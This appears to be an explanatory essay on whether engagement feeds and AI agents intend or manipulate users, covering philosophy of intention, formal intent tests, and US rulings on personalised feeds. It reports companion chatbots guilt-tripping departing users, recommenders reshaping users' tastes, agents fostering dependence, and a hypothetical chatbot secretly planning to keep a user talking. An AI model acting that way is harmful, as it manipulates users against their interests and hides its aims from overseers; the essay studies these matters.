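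Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, earn money when people keep talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, also from 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 conversations in which users said goodbye. In more than a third, the chatbot replied with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies increased how much people wrote after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly because of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. The study can't show where the tactics came from. A company may have written them into the chatbot's instructions, training for engagement may have favoured them, or the model may have picked them up from fiction in which lovers plead with each other to stay.

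Personal agents remember their users and act through their accounts, and they could also gain by changing how much the user relies on them. Someone who has stopped comparing prices or planning their own trips will return to the agent more often and be worse at judging its work. Reliance isn't bad in itself, since people also rely on good accountants. But if a developer rewarded an agent for long-term use, training could favour behaviour that leaves users less able to manage alone, even if nobody had asked for that. Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison would be easier to run on a personal agent than on a whole social network. The developer could train one copy of the agent with simulated users whose reliance can grow and another with simulated users whose reliance is fixed, then check whether the first copy explains less than the second or takes over more decisions that the user could have made.

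## Whether such a system can intend anything

If someone drew their neighbours into quarrels because quarrelsome people were easier to entertain, we would say they had done it intentionally. A feed could also draw its users into quarrels, and could even have engagement as its goal, without intending to change anyone. Any action has many results, and only some of them are reasons for acting. A feed intends to change its users by showing them disputes only if it shows the disputes because they will change them.

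### What intention adds to a goal

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the person "why?", meaning "what is your reason?". Someone pumping water might answer that they are filling a tank to supply a house. The question doesn't apply if they reply that they didn't know they were pumping. On this view, acting intentionally involves knowing what you are doing.

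An engineer can explain why the parking complaint is at the top of the feed by pointing to the comment weight of 10 and the 0.08 chance of a comment. The feed cannot explain it, and nothing inside the feed represents starting an argument between neighbours. So by Anscombe's standard, the feed doesn't start an argument intentionally. The standard may be too strict even for people. The blog post *setiya on intentional action* (2009) describes Donald Davidson's example of a teacher who means to make ten carbon copies at once but isn't sure of pressing hard enough. The teacher can make ten copies intentionally without knowing that they are doing so, though they do know what they are trying to do.

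Anscombe also compared a shopper's list with one made by a detective who follows the shopper. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that if the list and the basket don't match, the detective corrects the list but the shopper changes what is in the basket. The model that predicts comments works like the detective's list, because training corrects the prediction when users don't comment. The long-horizon system in the two-visit example is more like the shopper, since it can do better by changing the user.

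Davidson thought that acting for a reason requires a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind, which together cause the action. A simple feed comes close to this. The comment weight corresponds to the attitude and the predicted probability to the belief, and together they put the complaint first. But having the right cause does not always make an action intentional. Someone might plan to shake as a signal to an accomplice, and the plan might make them so nervous that they shake without meaning to. Philosophers call this causal deviance and still disagree about how to rule it out.

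Michael Bratman argued that intention involves a commitment that attitudes and beliefs leave out. You can want to spend tomorrow in Los Angeles and also want to spend it in Shenzhen, but you can't rationally intend both. An intention settles what you will do, so you keep to it without constantly reconsidering and work out the remaining steps around it. A feed that rescores every post at each request has settled nothing. The simulated recommender that first tested users, then polarised them, then benefited from the polarisation may not have settled anything either, because it could have learned a separate response to each situation. A personal agent that makes a list of tasks on Monday and is still working through it on Thursday is a better candidate for having intentions.

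### Means and side effects

Bratman also described two bomber pilots, in a passage reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*. In an updated version, two drone operators each launch a strike they know will kill the children in a school. The first wants the children dead because their deaths will weaken the enemy's will to fight. The second wants to destroy the munitions factory next door, and has taken the children's deaths seriously into account, but those deaths do not help destroy the factory.

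The children's deaths are a means for the first operator and a side effect for the second. If the children were going to die that morning anyway, the first operator would have no reason to launch, but the second would still launch. Many people think this difference matters morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* discusses the principle that a justification good enough for causing a harm as a side effect may not be enough for causing it as a means.

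Criminal law distinguishes between aiming at a result and knowing that it will follow, but often punishes both, as Ashton (2021) explains in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*. Under the American Model Penal Code, people act "purposely" if the result is their conscious object, and "knowingly" if they are aware that it is practically certain. English lawyers call these direct and oblique intent. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money may not want the passengers to die, but a jury can still find that they intended the deaths if they knew that these were virtually certain. People also directly intend the means they use, even if their final aim is good. For example, a court held that a defendant who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had intended to corrupt an official.

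Intent also matters outside criminal law. According to *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), the law uses intent to determine whether an act such as agreeing has legal effect, to allocate blame, and to trigger duties concerning risk.

### Legal definitions for algorithms

In one English murder case, the trial judge told the jury that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see what he intended. Ashton points out that people can look inside an algorithm, and offers definitions that they could use when they do. An algorithm directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

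1. It could have acted differently.
2. It can observe or infer the result.
3. By its own estimate, the action could cause the result.
4. It aims at the result, either explicitly or because it passed over an action that it estimated was less likely to cause it.

The two-post feed meets all four conditions when the outcome is comments on the parking complaint. It could have shown the cooking clip instead, it logs comments, it predicts that the complaint is more likely to get one, and its formula rewards them. It doesn't meet them when the outcome is a change in the user's tastes, which it neither observes nor predicts.

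The second half of condition 4 is too broad. Suppose the feed predicts that the complaint is more likely to make the user block its author, and the formula counts blocks against a post. If the expected comments outweigh the expected blocks, the feed shows the complaint anyway. It has passed over a post less likely to lead to a block, so by this definition it intends the block. It would be more accurate to say it accepted the risk. Ashton included the second half because courts infer aims from conduct, as when someone fires a loaded gun at another person's head, but concedes that it needs care.

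A side effect is obliquely intended if the algorithm is almost certain that it will follow, either from the action or from the action's success. The second condition covers a bomber whose bomb will probably fail but would almost certainly cause the side effect if it worked. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), warns that without this category, narrow definitions can label unacceptable outcomes as unintended. But the category only covers effects that the algorithm predicts, so a company could keep its feed from obliquely intending harm to sleep by never training it to predict sleep. Courts have sometimes treated wilful blindness in people as knowledge, but here the company would be wilfully blind, rather than the algorithm.

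It is harder to say what a system trained by Q-learning foresees, since its reward estimates include no explicit prediction of events. Ashton thinks such systems plan implicitly, because later rewards feed back into the estimates. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses a definition of intention from the legal philosopher Antony Duff that doesn't require planning. The agent has to want the result, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The paper admits that this may stretch the word "belief" too far.

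The two-visit example suggests that it does. Showing disputes first yielded 20.5 minutes both when they changed half the users and when they changed nobody but revealed which users had liked disputes all along. A system that stored only the number 20.5 would behave identically in both cases. It may believe, in a thin sense, that showing disputes first increases engagement, but it's hard to see how it could believe that disputes change people.

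### Would it act differently if the outcome were guaranteed?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn the question about the drone operators into a formal definition. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

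In symbols, the agent intends the outcomes Y if, for some alternative,

expected utility of what it did ≤ expected utility of the alternative, with Y fixed as it would have been

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The last requirement keeps side effects out, and also allows for several reasons at once.

In the original two-visit example, only the long-horizon feed showed disputes to new users. Both feeds would do so if disputes held an ordinary user for 11 minutes instead of 8 and broad content still held that user for 10. Disputes would still have a one-half chance of producing a narrow user. A narrow user would spend 15 minutes at the next visit, and an unchanged user would spend 11. The short-horizon feed counts only the first visit, while the long-horizon feed counts both.

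| First visit | Short-horizon score | Long-horizon score |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 11 | 24 |
| Broad content | 10 | 21 |
| Broad content, with the change in tastes guaranteed | 10 | 23 |
| Broad content, with 11 minutes today guaranteed | 11 | 22 |
| Broad content, with both guaranteed | 11 | 24 |

For the short-horizon feed, broad content becomes as good as disputes once it is guaranteed to hold the user for 11 minutes. Guaranteeing the change in tastes makes no difference, so this feed intends the 11 minutes and the change is a side effect. For the long-horizon feed, broad content becomes as good as disputes only when both outcomes are guaranteed, so it intends both. Only the long-horizon feed intends to change the user's tastes, even though both feeds show the user the same posts.

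Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to its utility. This can settle some cases without any calculation. The short-horizon feed's score ends with today's minutes, so users' tastes aren't on such a path. With a longer horizon they are, so the feed could intend to change them, but this doesn't prove that it does. An agent also doesn't intend every outcome that raises its score. If a user falls asleep with the app running, the extra minutes raise the feed's score, but the feed didn't intend them because they would have accrued whatever it showed.

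The difference matters when an engineer hides disputes. A short-horizon feed will show whatever is next most engaging, while a long-horizon feed, once retrained, will tend to favour other posts that change users in the same way.

The definition is also hardest to apply where retraining is involved, because it assumes an agent that takes account of the guarantee. Ward and colleagues apply a version based only on behaviour to a game-playing agent that had learned to run to the right because the coin was always there. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent kept running, so by this test it hadn't intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did adapt, which counts as intending to get the coin. Like the first agent, a long-horizon feed with frozen weights might keep showing disputes even after somebody had guaranteed the change in tastes. If it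 adapts only after retraining, the intention in the table belongs to the feed and its training together, and it is doubtful whether the running model has it.

### Scoring how intentional a system looks

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a broader measure, the Functional Intentionality Test (FIT). It measures how much a system's behaviour resembles that of someone who acts intentionally, rather than whether the system intended a particular outcome. Evaluators score the system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions and average the scores. An average below 1 is level 0, and 3.6 or more is level 4, the highest. Chiappetta and Mahari give a hypothetical contract-drafting assistant about 3.0, or level 3, and suggest that at that level a lawyer should have to approve its key clauses.

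They don't score a feed or a personal agent. The figures below are rough guesses for the two-post feed and an agent that manages someone's email and purchases.

| Dimension | Evidence for a high score | Two-post feed | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keeps to a stable objective | 3 | 3 |
| Foresight | Anticipates later consequences | 1 | 3 |
| Volition | Starts tasks without a prompt | 0 | 3 |
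| Temporal commitment | Keeps a plan going despite interruptions | 0 | 4 |
| Coherence | Fits means to ends across several steps | 2 | 3 |
| Average | | 1.2 (level 1) | 3.2 (level 3) |

A feed is hard to score for purpose, which Chiappetta and Mahari define as behaviour organised around a stable objective. A user's requests cannot stop the feed from ranking by engagement, but an engineer can redirect it by editing one number.

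The average can also hide the scores that matter most. A feed that predicts exactly how each post will change its user, and consistently exploits this, could score 4 for purpose, foresight and coherence. But if it acts only when someone opens the app and keeps no plan between visits, it scores 0 for the other two, and its average is 2.4. That puts it at level 2, which Chiappetta and Mahari say might suit some contexts. A personal agent that reliably pays the gas bill would score higher. Chiappetta and Mahari describe the test as an unvalidated proposal with provisional thresholds, and say that systems might game it. It seems more useful for deciding how closely to supervise a system than whether the system meant to do something.

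### Does manipulation need intention?

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify four elements that a definition of manipulation might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to influence them.

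Incentive, intent and harm are each difficult to use as criteria for manipulation. A system may have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it, while an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance. Nobody agrees on how to measure intent, but a definition that leaves it out would count a system as a manipulator if it tried something harmful once while exploring at random. Judgements of harm depend on values. A program that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn is also built to change them, and most people would welcome that.

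Carroll and colleagues think that covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because someone who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives counterexamples. Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are usually obvious to their target, but people commonly call them manipulative. The companion chatbots that made users feel guilty for saying goodbye did so fairly openly. A user could recognise the guilt trip and still not know that its purpose was to lengthen the conversation, and some definitions require only that the purpose be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from them.

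Klenk describes manipulation as careless influence, which requires neither intent nor covertness. *Interpersonal Manipulation* develops this account, in which manipulators are negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. They needn't want to mislead anyone. They choose whatever works, and any damage to the person's reasoning is a side effect. Even the short-horizon feed fits this description. It shows the parking complaint because people react to it, whether or not it gives them a good reason to stay.

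But the feed picks the cooking clip by the same rule. If indifference is enough for manipulation, the feed manipulates people even when it shows them a recipe they are glad to have found. Klenk's defenders could reply that a driver who shuts their eyes is careless even if they happen to hit nobody. A harder problem is that negligence normally means failing to take the care one should have taken, and a ranking formula can't have a duty of care. One can say instead that the feed's selection method is insensitive to users' reasons. That describes the design fault well, but it means that the people who chose the method were careless, not the feed.

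Others think that only persons can manipulate. Several definitions in the encyclopedia entry on manipulation, including those of Gregory Whitfield, Jason Hanna and Massimo Renzo, require someone to influence another person intentionally or deliberately. If a feed can't intend anything in the full sense, it manipulates nobody, just as faulty brakes don't assault anyone. Any manipulation is done by people who use the feed for that purpose.

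Carroll and colleagues worry about cases where there are no such people. A/B tests could favour a feed that changes its users without anyone at the company having planned it. Strictly, nobody would then have manipulated the users, though the effect on them would be the same. One reply is that manipulation doesn't require a plan to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who thinks it is enough to intend some aim and be reckless about how one achieves it. A company that knows its feed may be changing people, and raises engagement anyway, could meet this condition. A company unaware of this risk would not, since recklessness in English law requires awareness of the risk.

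This reply keeps the ordinary meaning of manipulation and still covers many of the cases people worry about. For the rest, a rule against the harm would protect users better than a rule against manipulation. The EU's AI Act bans certain "purposefully" manipulative techniques. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes interpreting that word using Carroll and colleagues' definition of intent, so that a systematic pattern of influence would count even if the system doesn't reason like a human. That reading would cover a long-horizon feed more easily than a short-horizon one that did as much harm by accident.

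### A chatbot that writes down its plan

Unlike a ranking formula, a language model can answer Anscombe's question. If a companion chatbot writes in its private reasoning, "She is about to leave, so I'll ask about her sister to keep her talking", and then asks about the sister, this looks like an intention stated in plain words.

Ward and colleagues tested a harmless version with GPT-4. They gave it the goal of making the user say "banana" and told it that the user would first have to say "monkey". The model wrote that it needed to get "monkey" first, and hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. Once the user said "monkey", it moved on to "banana". In a simpler version, it stopped steering if the user had already mentioned a banana but carried on if they had mentioned an apple. By the guaranteed-outcome test, it intended to make the user say "banana". The goal came from the researchers, but the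 intention could still be real, since an employee who follows an instruction also acts intentionally.

The sentence about the sister is weaker evidence on its own, because the model was trained on many stories in which people scheme and could be continuing one. A forum proposal, *If it talks like it thinks, does it think*, suggests testing whether such statements come from something consistent inside a model or depend only on the prompt. If the plan disappears when an engineer slightly rewords the instructions, there was probably no settled intention behind it.

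Davidson's account suggests a second test of whether the plan causes the question. An engineer could delete the sentence stating the plan, or replace it with a plan to let the user go, and have the model continue from there. If the reply still includes the question about the sister, the written plan at most described a choice made elsewhere in the network. If the reply is a goodnight instead, the plan helped cause the question. The plan must also cause its result in the right way. It would be causal deviance if a plan to keep the user talking made the model's answer so muddled that she stayed to ask what it meant.

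The guaranteed-outcome test would require telling the model that the user will stay for another hour regardless. If it still asks about her sister, it may have been asking because of the topic rather than to keep her talking. But the added information can affect the model's response for other reasons. Ward and colleagues had GPT-4 translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More probably, it hadn't connected the text with C-4 until the user named it, or the word made it give more weight to harm. Similarly, being told that the user will stay for another hour might lead the chatbot to take her need for sleep into account. An engineer would have to phrase the guarantee in many ways and check whether the result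 held.

On Bratman's account, the plan should also survive a change of subject, lead to new steps when the question about the sister fails, and rule out replies that would help the user leave. A model that passed all these tests would have an intention in the sense that Davidson, Bratman and Ward and colleagues describe, and it would be reasonable to predict its next move on that basis. Someone who thinks that intention requires consciousness would still deny that the model had one, because these tests do not test for consciousness.

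The written sentence isn't necessary for an intention either. People often act on intentions they never put into words, and a model might do the same. If a developer trained the chatbot not to write such plans, it might stop writing the sentence but still ask about the sister. The developer would then lose the easiest evidence of the plan without knowing whether the plan was gone.

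## Whose purpose the system serves: model, company or user

A chatbot that plans to keep someone talking may have an intention of its own and still serve someone else's purpose, like a salesperson who follows the firm's script. A feed can serve someone's purpose even if it intends nothing. When it puts the parking complaint first, it might be serving an end of its own, the company's interest in longer sessions, or the interests the user has revealed by clicking. American judges have had to take a position on this since 2024, because the US Constitution protects a company's own expression, and a feed that only reflects users' preferences may not express anything.

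### Goals that people put into the machine

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa accepts that AI systems can be agents but traces their goals to people. Engineers sometimes call a machine autonomous if it runs without human intervention. In a more demanding sense, an autonomous system acts to achieve goals, or even sets them. Popa thinks learning systems can be autonomous in this second sense, but complains that the engineering literature doesn't specify whose goals they pursue.

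Popa's example is software that monitors people's mental health. It learns for itself which messages are warning signs, and in uncertain cases it overestimates the risk to the user. The software's workings alone can't explain this bias, which makes sense only because the designers wanted people to seek help. Any goals the software sets along the way are sub-goals of the one it was given.

Popa adopts a minimal definition of agency from Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent is distinct from its surroundings and does something by itself, according to a goal or norm. An animal's norms, such as survival, come from evolution, while an AI system's norms come from a problem that people want to solve. Popa prefers this definition to one by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, which only requires an agent to interact with its surroundings, operate by itself and adapt. Because their definition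 leaves out goals, it also leaves out the designers. Popa concludes that AI systems are agents but not morally responsible, and that responsibility lies with the people who design and deploy them.

This fits the two-post feed well, since the comment weight is 10 only because somebody wanted comments. But where a goal comes from doesn't settle whose it is. A child may take up chess because her parents want her to, and later play for her own reasons. Natural selection gave people hunger, but that doesn't make the hunger natural selection's. A better reason for saying that the feed's goal belongs to the designers is that they still control it, since an engineer can change it directly by cutting the weight from 10 to 1.

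That reason is weaker for learned goals. When researchers moved the coin, the game-playing agent kept running to the right, even though this no longer served the goal of collecting coins. Similarly, if a recommender kept favouring quarrels after they had stopped raising engagement, even with fresh logs to learn from, the tendency would be neither the designers' goal nor a means to it. One could reasonably call the tendency the model's own, since engineers would have to look for it in the model. Describing it this way would help them repair the feed, but it wouldn't make the model answerable for the quarrels.

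### The company as an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can have a purpose of its own, beyond what the people who work there want. They call an organisation a group agent if it forms beliefs and goals and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. Its views can differ from those of its members, as a voting puzzle shows. Suppose three executives must decide whether to keep the comment weight of 10, and agree to keep it only if it lengthens sessions and does no serious harm.

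| | Does it lengthen sessions? | Is it free of serious harm? | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Head of safety | Yes | No | No |
| Head of finance | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on the last question, they drop the weight, but that decision contradicts the majority's view of both reasons and would be awkward to explain to shareholders or a court. To avoid this, many organisations settle the reasons first and let the decision follow. If the company does so, it keeps the weight, although two of its three executives think it should go. Nobody could have worked out that decision by polling the executives on whether to keep the weight.

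A/B testing can take the decision even further from individuals. Suppose a company launches any version of the feed that raises time spent without setting off any of a list of warnings. This rule keeps selecting for time spent even as engineers are replaced, and even though each of them may care about something else. The purpose then lies in the rule and in the people in charge, who remain willing to follow it.

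*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) compares corporations with AI systems. Both can be non-human agents that pursue goals, and both raise the question of whether the people behind them are always responsible for what the corporation or system does. List tentatively thinks that an AI system, like a corporation, could itself bear responsibility under certain conditions. But List and Pettit set demanding conditions for holding a group agent responsible. The agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which one it takes.

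A platform company can meet all of these conditions. It can commission research on harm, discuss the results and change the weights. Its feed may face a choice that matters morally, such as whether to show a child a dangerous stunt, and its output determines what the child sees. But the feed cannot judge an option to be wrong unless someone has built that judgement into a filter or a penalty. This contrast depends on what companies can do with reasons and evidence, so someone who doubts that companies literally believe or want anything can still accept it.

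### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

Companies describe their purposes in flattering terms. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who applied cybernetics to organisations, proposed ignoring such descriptions, and his maxim was that "the purpose of a system is what it does". He meant it as a starting point for investigation, because what a system does is a fact, whereas an investigator learns very little from stated good intentions. He thought there was no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do something it constantly fails to do.

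The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander attacked Stafford Beer's maxim in April 2025, in *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*. He argued that a hospital that cures two-thirds of its cancer patients does not aim to cure only two-thirds, and that New York does not run its buses in order to emit carbon dioxide. He complained that people mostly use the maxim to accuse institutions of wanting their worst results. Defenders replied that Beer never meant every side effect, only results that an organisation keeps producing, knows about and does nothing to change, whatever its stated aims.

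Taken literally, the maxim that a system's purpose is what it does fails, because any system has countless effects that are not its purpose, such as the heat from a feed's servers. The defenders' version, which counts only the results an organisation knows about and continues to produce, is more plausible, but a hospital also knows that it can't cure some patients, and carries on. The hospital would cure them if it could, so it helps to ask what an organisation would give up to avoid a result. Suppose that engineers find a version of the feed that causes half as many quarrels and holds people just as long. A company that adopts it has treated the quarrels as an unwanted side effect. If the quieter version instead reduces time spent by 0.3% and the company turns it down, the quarrels still aren't its purpose, but it has chosen to let other people suffer them to keep that 0.3%.

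Outsiders rarely see these choices, because the records of the tests stay inside the company. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) says leaks and whistleblowers have shown that companies knew their engagement features were profitable and bad for users. If so, the companies can't call the harm an accident. But EPIC is a campaign group that backed California in court, so it isn't a neutral source, and what a company knew about one feature in one year may not hold for another.

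### The user's share

Users can influence a feed without it serving their purposes. The case for saying that the feed serves the user rests on data, since the feed would look different if this user and similar users had behaved differently. But fish influence the design of a fishing lure in the same way, because the angler designs it around what they bite at, and the lure doesn't serve the fish's purposes.

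A feed can serve its users, because they often enjoy what it shows them. But they also have purposes that their clicks don't record. For example, someone who wants to be asleep by eleven may still be scrolling at one. A "not interested" button gives that person some control, but the company decides how much pressing it affects the feed.

California's SB 976, a law on feeds for minors, distinguishes between what a user asks for and what a company infers. It restricts feeds that select posts using information about the user or the user's device, but exempts media that the user has "expressly and unambiguously" requested. A teenager can therefore search for cookery videos or ask to see one cook's posts, but the platform needs a parent's consent to build a feed based on the teenager lingering over cookery videos.

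### Four rulings on whose expression a feed is

The constitutional dispute began in 2021, when Florida and Texas limited the power of large platforms to remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because they had not considered the full range of situations the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan nevertheless wrote for the majority that a platform is expressing itself when it applies its own content standards to its main feed, much as a newspaper does when it decides what to print. In footnote 5, she said the Court was not addressing feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online".

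Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the majority but raised harder cases. One was an algorithm that automatically shows each user whatever it predicts they will like. Another was a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave it to determine what is hateful. Barrett doubted that a person had made an expressive choice in such cases.

Eight weeks later, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, used *Moody* against a platform. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, had died after attempting a dangerous dare that appeared in her "For You" feed, and her mother sued. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. The court reasoned that if selecting and arranging posts is the platform's own expression, TikTok's recommendation of the video was also its own, and Section 230 did not protect it. The judges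 noted that TikTok's algorithm drew on the user's age and other demographic data as well as her online activity, and suggested that the answer might have been different if she had searched for the video. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit, another appeals court, reached the opposite result in *M.P. v. Meta*, treating the ranking of other people's posts as ordinary publishing that Section 230 covers.

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, then challenged SB 976. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Nelson (2025), writing for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, placed algorithms on a spectrum. The more an algorithm carries out human editorial directions, the more likely it is to be expressive, while one that only gives users what they appear to want "probably is not expressive". A court needs to know how a feed works to place it on the spectrum. NetChoice had more than a hundred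 members but had submitted declarations about the operation of only YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, so the court did not let it bring this claim on its members' behalf. Two months later, Meta sued in its own name, giving that ruling as its reason in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025).

The Ninth Circuit took a different view of SB 976's ban on platforms showing minors how many likes a post had received. Nelson held that a like count is speech because it conveys specific information, so California probably couldn't ban it. Putting a post first because a teenager will probably like it, however, may not be speech.

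That left Judge Davila to apply the spectrum to the feeds of Meta, TikTok and Google. In his order of 5 August 2026, he let California enforce the law and called the personalised feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests.

### Testing the mirror argument

Davila's reasoning can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. The company sets the objective, but an algorithm chooses the items.
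2. Only a choice of content expresses a judgement.
3. The algorithm predicts what users themselves will find interesting.
4. So the personalised feed conveys no message from the company.

For the first premise, Davila used an image from the hearing, in which companies in effect tell users "we are showing you ____ because we think you will find it interesting" and leave the algorithm to fill in the blank. A user may get a series of cat videos without anyone in the boardroom having decided that cats are good animals. This fairly describes how the parking complaint gets to the top of the two-post feed. But executives don't pick out individual posts when they enforce a ban on nudity either, and software does much of that work too, so the difference must lie in the rule. People have already filled in the blank when they ban nudity, because the ban refers to a kind of content, while a weight on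 comments doesn't.

On this reading, the premise holds for the basic formula but not for every adjustment platforms make to it. Facebook was deciding whose posts people should see when it changed its ranking in 2018 to show more from friends and less from brands, and so was Twitter when it multiplied the scores of paying subscribers. A feed with many such adjustments belongs nearer the expressive end of Nelson's spectrum. Barrett's AI tool is hard to place at all, because its owners specified "hateful" content but left the tool to determine what the word covers.

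The companies objected to the second premise, arguing that people chose engagement as the objective and that this choice is also a judgement. Davila replied that human involvement can't turn something into a message if it wasn't one already. He contrasted personalisation with content rules, which carry a "moral valence" because they condemn things such as hate speech. The First Amendment scholar Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, sides with the companies. He thinks programmers make an editorial choice when they decide to show people what will interest them, and he doubts that constitutional protection should depend on whether a choice is a moral one.

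Calvert is right that editorial judgement doesn't require a moral purpose. A magazine editor who prints whatever readers will enjoy is still exercising it. But Davila's argument doesn't depend on the moral test. A supermarket may put the milk at the back so that customers have to walk past everything else. That decision is deliberate and commercial, but it doesn't express an opinion about milk to customers. The choice to maximise engagement looks similar. The companies' argument about human judgement gives good reason to think that their feeds serve the companies' purposes, but much weaker reason to think that the feeds express the companies' views.

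The third premise is the least convincing. Two platforms with the same user, posts and predictions will put different posts first if their comment weights differ enough, so the ranking doesn't simply mirror the user. The company decides how much weight to give each probability predicted from the user's behaviour.

A mirror also doesn't change the people it reflects, but in the experiment on X, some people's earlier feeds helped to form the interests that their later feeds reflected. Even if such effects are small, "merely" is too strong. Other parts of Davila's order are also hard to reconcile with the comparison to a mirror. He refers to maximising engagement by "algorithmic manipulation", and accepts that recommenders may promote posts encouraging self-harm, which the companies condemn in their own rules.

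The conclusion that a feed conveys no message from the company could hold even if the feed doesn't reflect what its users want. Moving the milk in a shop changes what people buy without making a statement, and a feed could distort or change its users' wants in the same way. Dropping the claim that feeds reflect users' wants would also help California with another objection. Calvert complains that the law makes it harder for minors to find lawful material they want to see, and Davila answers that they can still search for it. The more accurately a feed reflects what young people want, the more they lose when the state restricts it, so a defender of the law does better to argue that the feed reflects their wishes badly.

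Calvert thinks it is impossible to separate personalisation from content rules, because real feeds mix the two. He points out that in *Moody*, Kagan found the platforms' judgements about content in the feeds that users see. Davila replied that the companies themselves describe content rules as a separate, earlier step, which SB 976 leaves alone. This reply works for posts that a platform removes altogether. It works less well for posts that a platform demotes, because demotion can happen within the ranking, where it is weighed against predicted engagement. But a platform could demote a post for everyone without using any individual's history, so it could probably obey the law and keep its standards.

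The ruling is preliminary, and Davila noted that further evidence could change the outcome. The companies appealed. Later in August he refused to suspend the law in the meantime because they had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The latest reported step is California's filing at the Ninth Circuit on 6 October, in which the state argued that personalised feeds are habit-forming and harm children, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). That argument is about the feeds' effects on people, so it could succeed whether or not the feeds mirror their users.

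### Blaming the algorithm and blaming the company

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described what he called a responsibility gap. The makers of a learning machine can't fully predict or control what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them for it. The machine itself isn't the kind of thing one can blame, so when it causes harm, there may be nobody to blame.

A feed could produce a responsibility gap. Suppose A/B tests favour a version that starts quarrels between neighbours. The engineer who wrote it was trying to lengthen sessions, the manager who approved it saw time spent rise by 0.3%, and neither knew about the quarrels. The algorithm may have caused them, but it can't pay compensation or feel shame. Popa thinks the apparent gap comes from describing AI behaviour without the human goals behind it. Including those goals helps, because it identifies people who could have chosen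 differently. But it doesn't close the gap completely, because their goal was longer sessions, and people can pursue a legitimate goal carefully and still cause harm.

An organisation may be at fault even when no individual in it did anything very wrong. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. A manslaughter prosecution of the company still failed, because English law at the time required prosecutors to show that a sufficiently senior individual was guilty. List and Pettit argue that such cases are a reason to hold the group responsible as well as its members, because otherwise people could escape blame by organising themselves so that no individual is fully guilty.

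Their argument applies well to a platform. The company set up the tests, chose the metric used to judge them and kept the profits. It may not have foreseen quarrels about parking, but it could have foreseen that selecting for time spent would increase it in ways nobody had planned. The owner of an unpredictable dog can't use its unpredictability as an excuse, because that was the reason to keep it on a lead. The company could have surveyed users or looked at what people were commenting on before launching the new version.

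Some harms will remain that no reasonable check would have caught. Nobody is to blame for these, but someone can still be required to pay for them. The law already makes manufacturers pay for some defective products without proof of carelessness. List similarly proposes that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have made them capable of acting as moral agents or someone has taken on the liability. A feed is far from capable of acting as a moral agent, so under this proposal someone would have to take on liability for it.

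Holding the company responsible also risks making shareholders bear the fine while executives who knew about a harm keep their bonuses. List and Pettit don't intend corporate responsibility to replace individual responsibility. An executive who read the research and rejected the quieter version of the feed bears more responsibility than an engineer who never saw it. So far, authorities have mostly pursued companies, as New Mexico did when it won its judgment against Meta.

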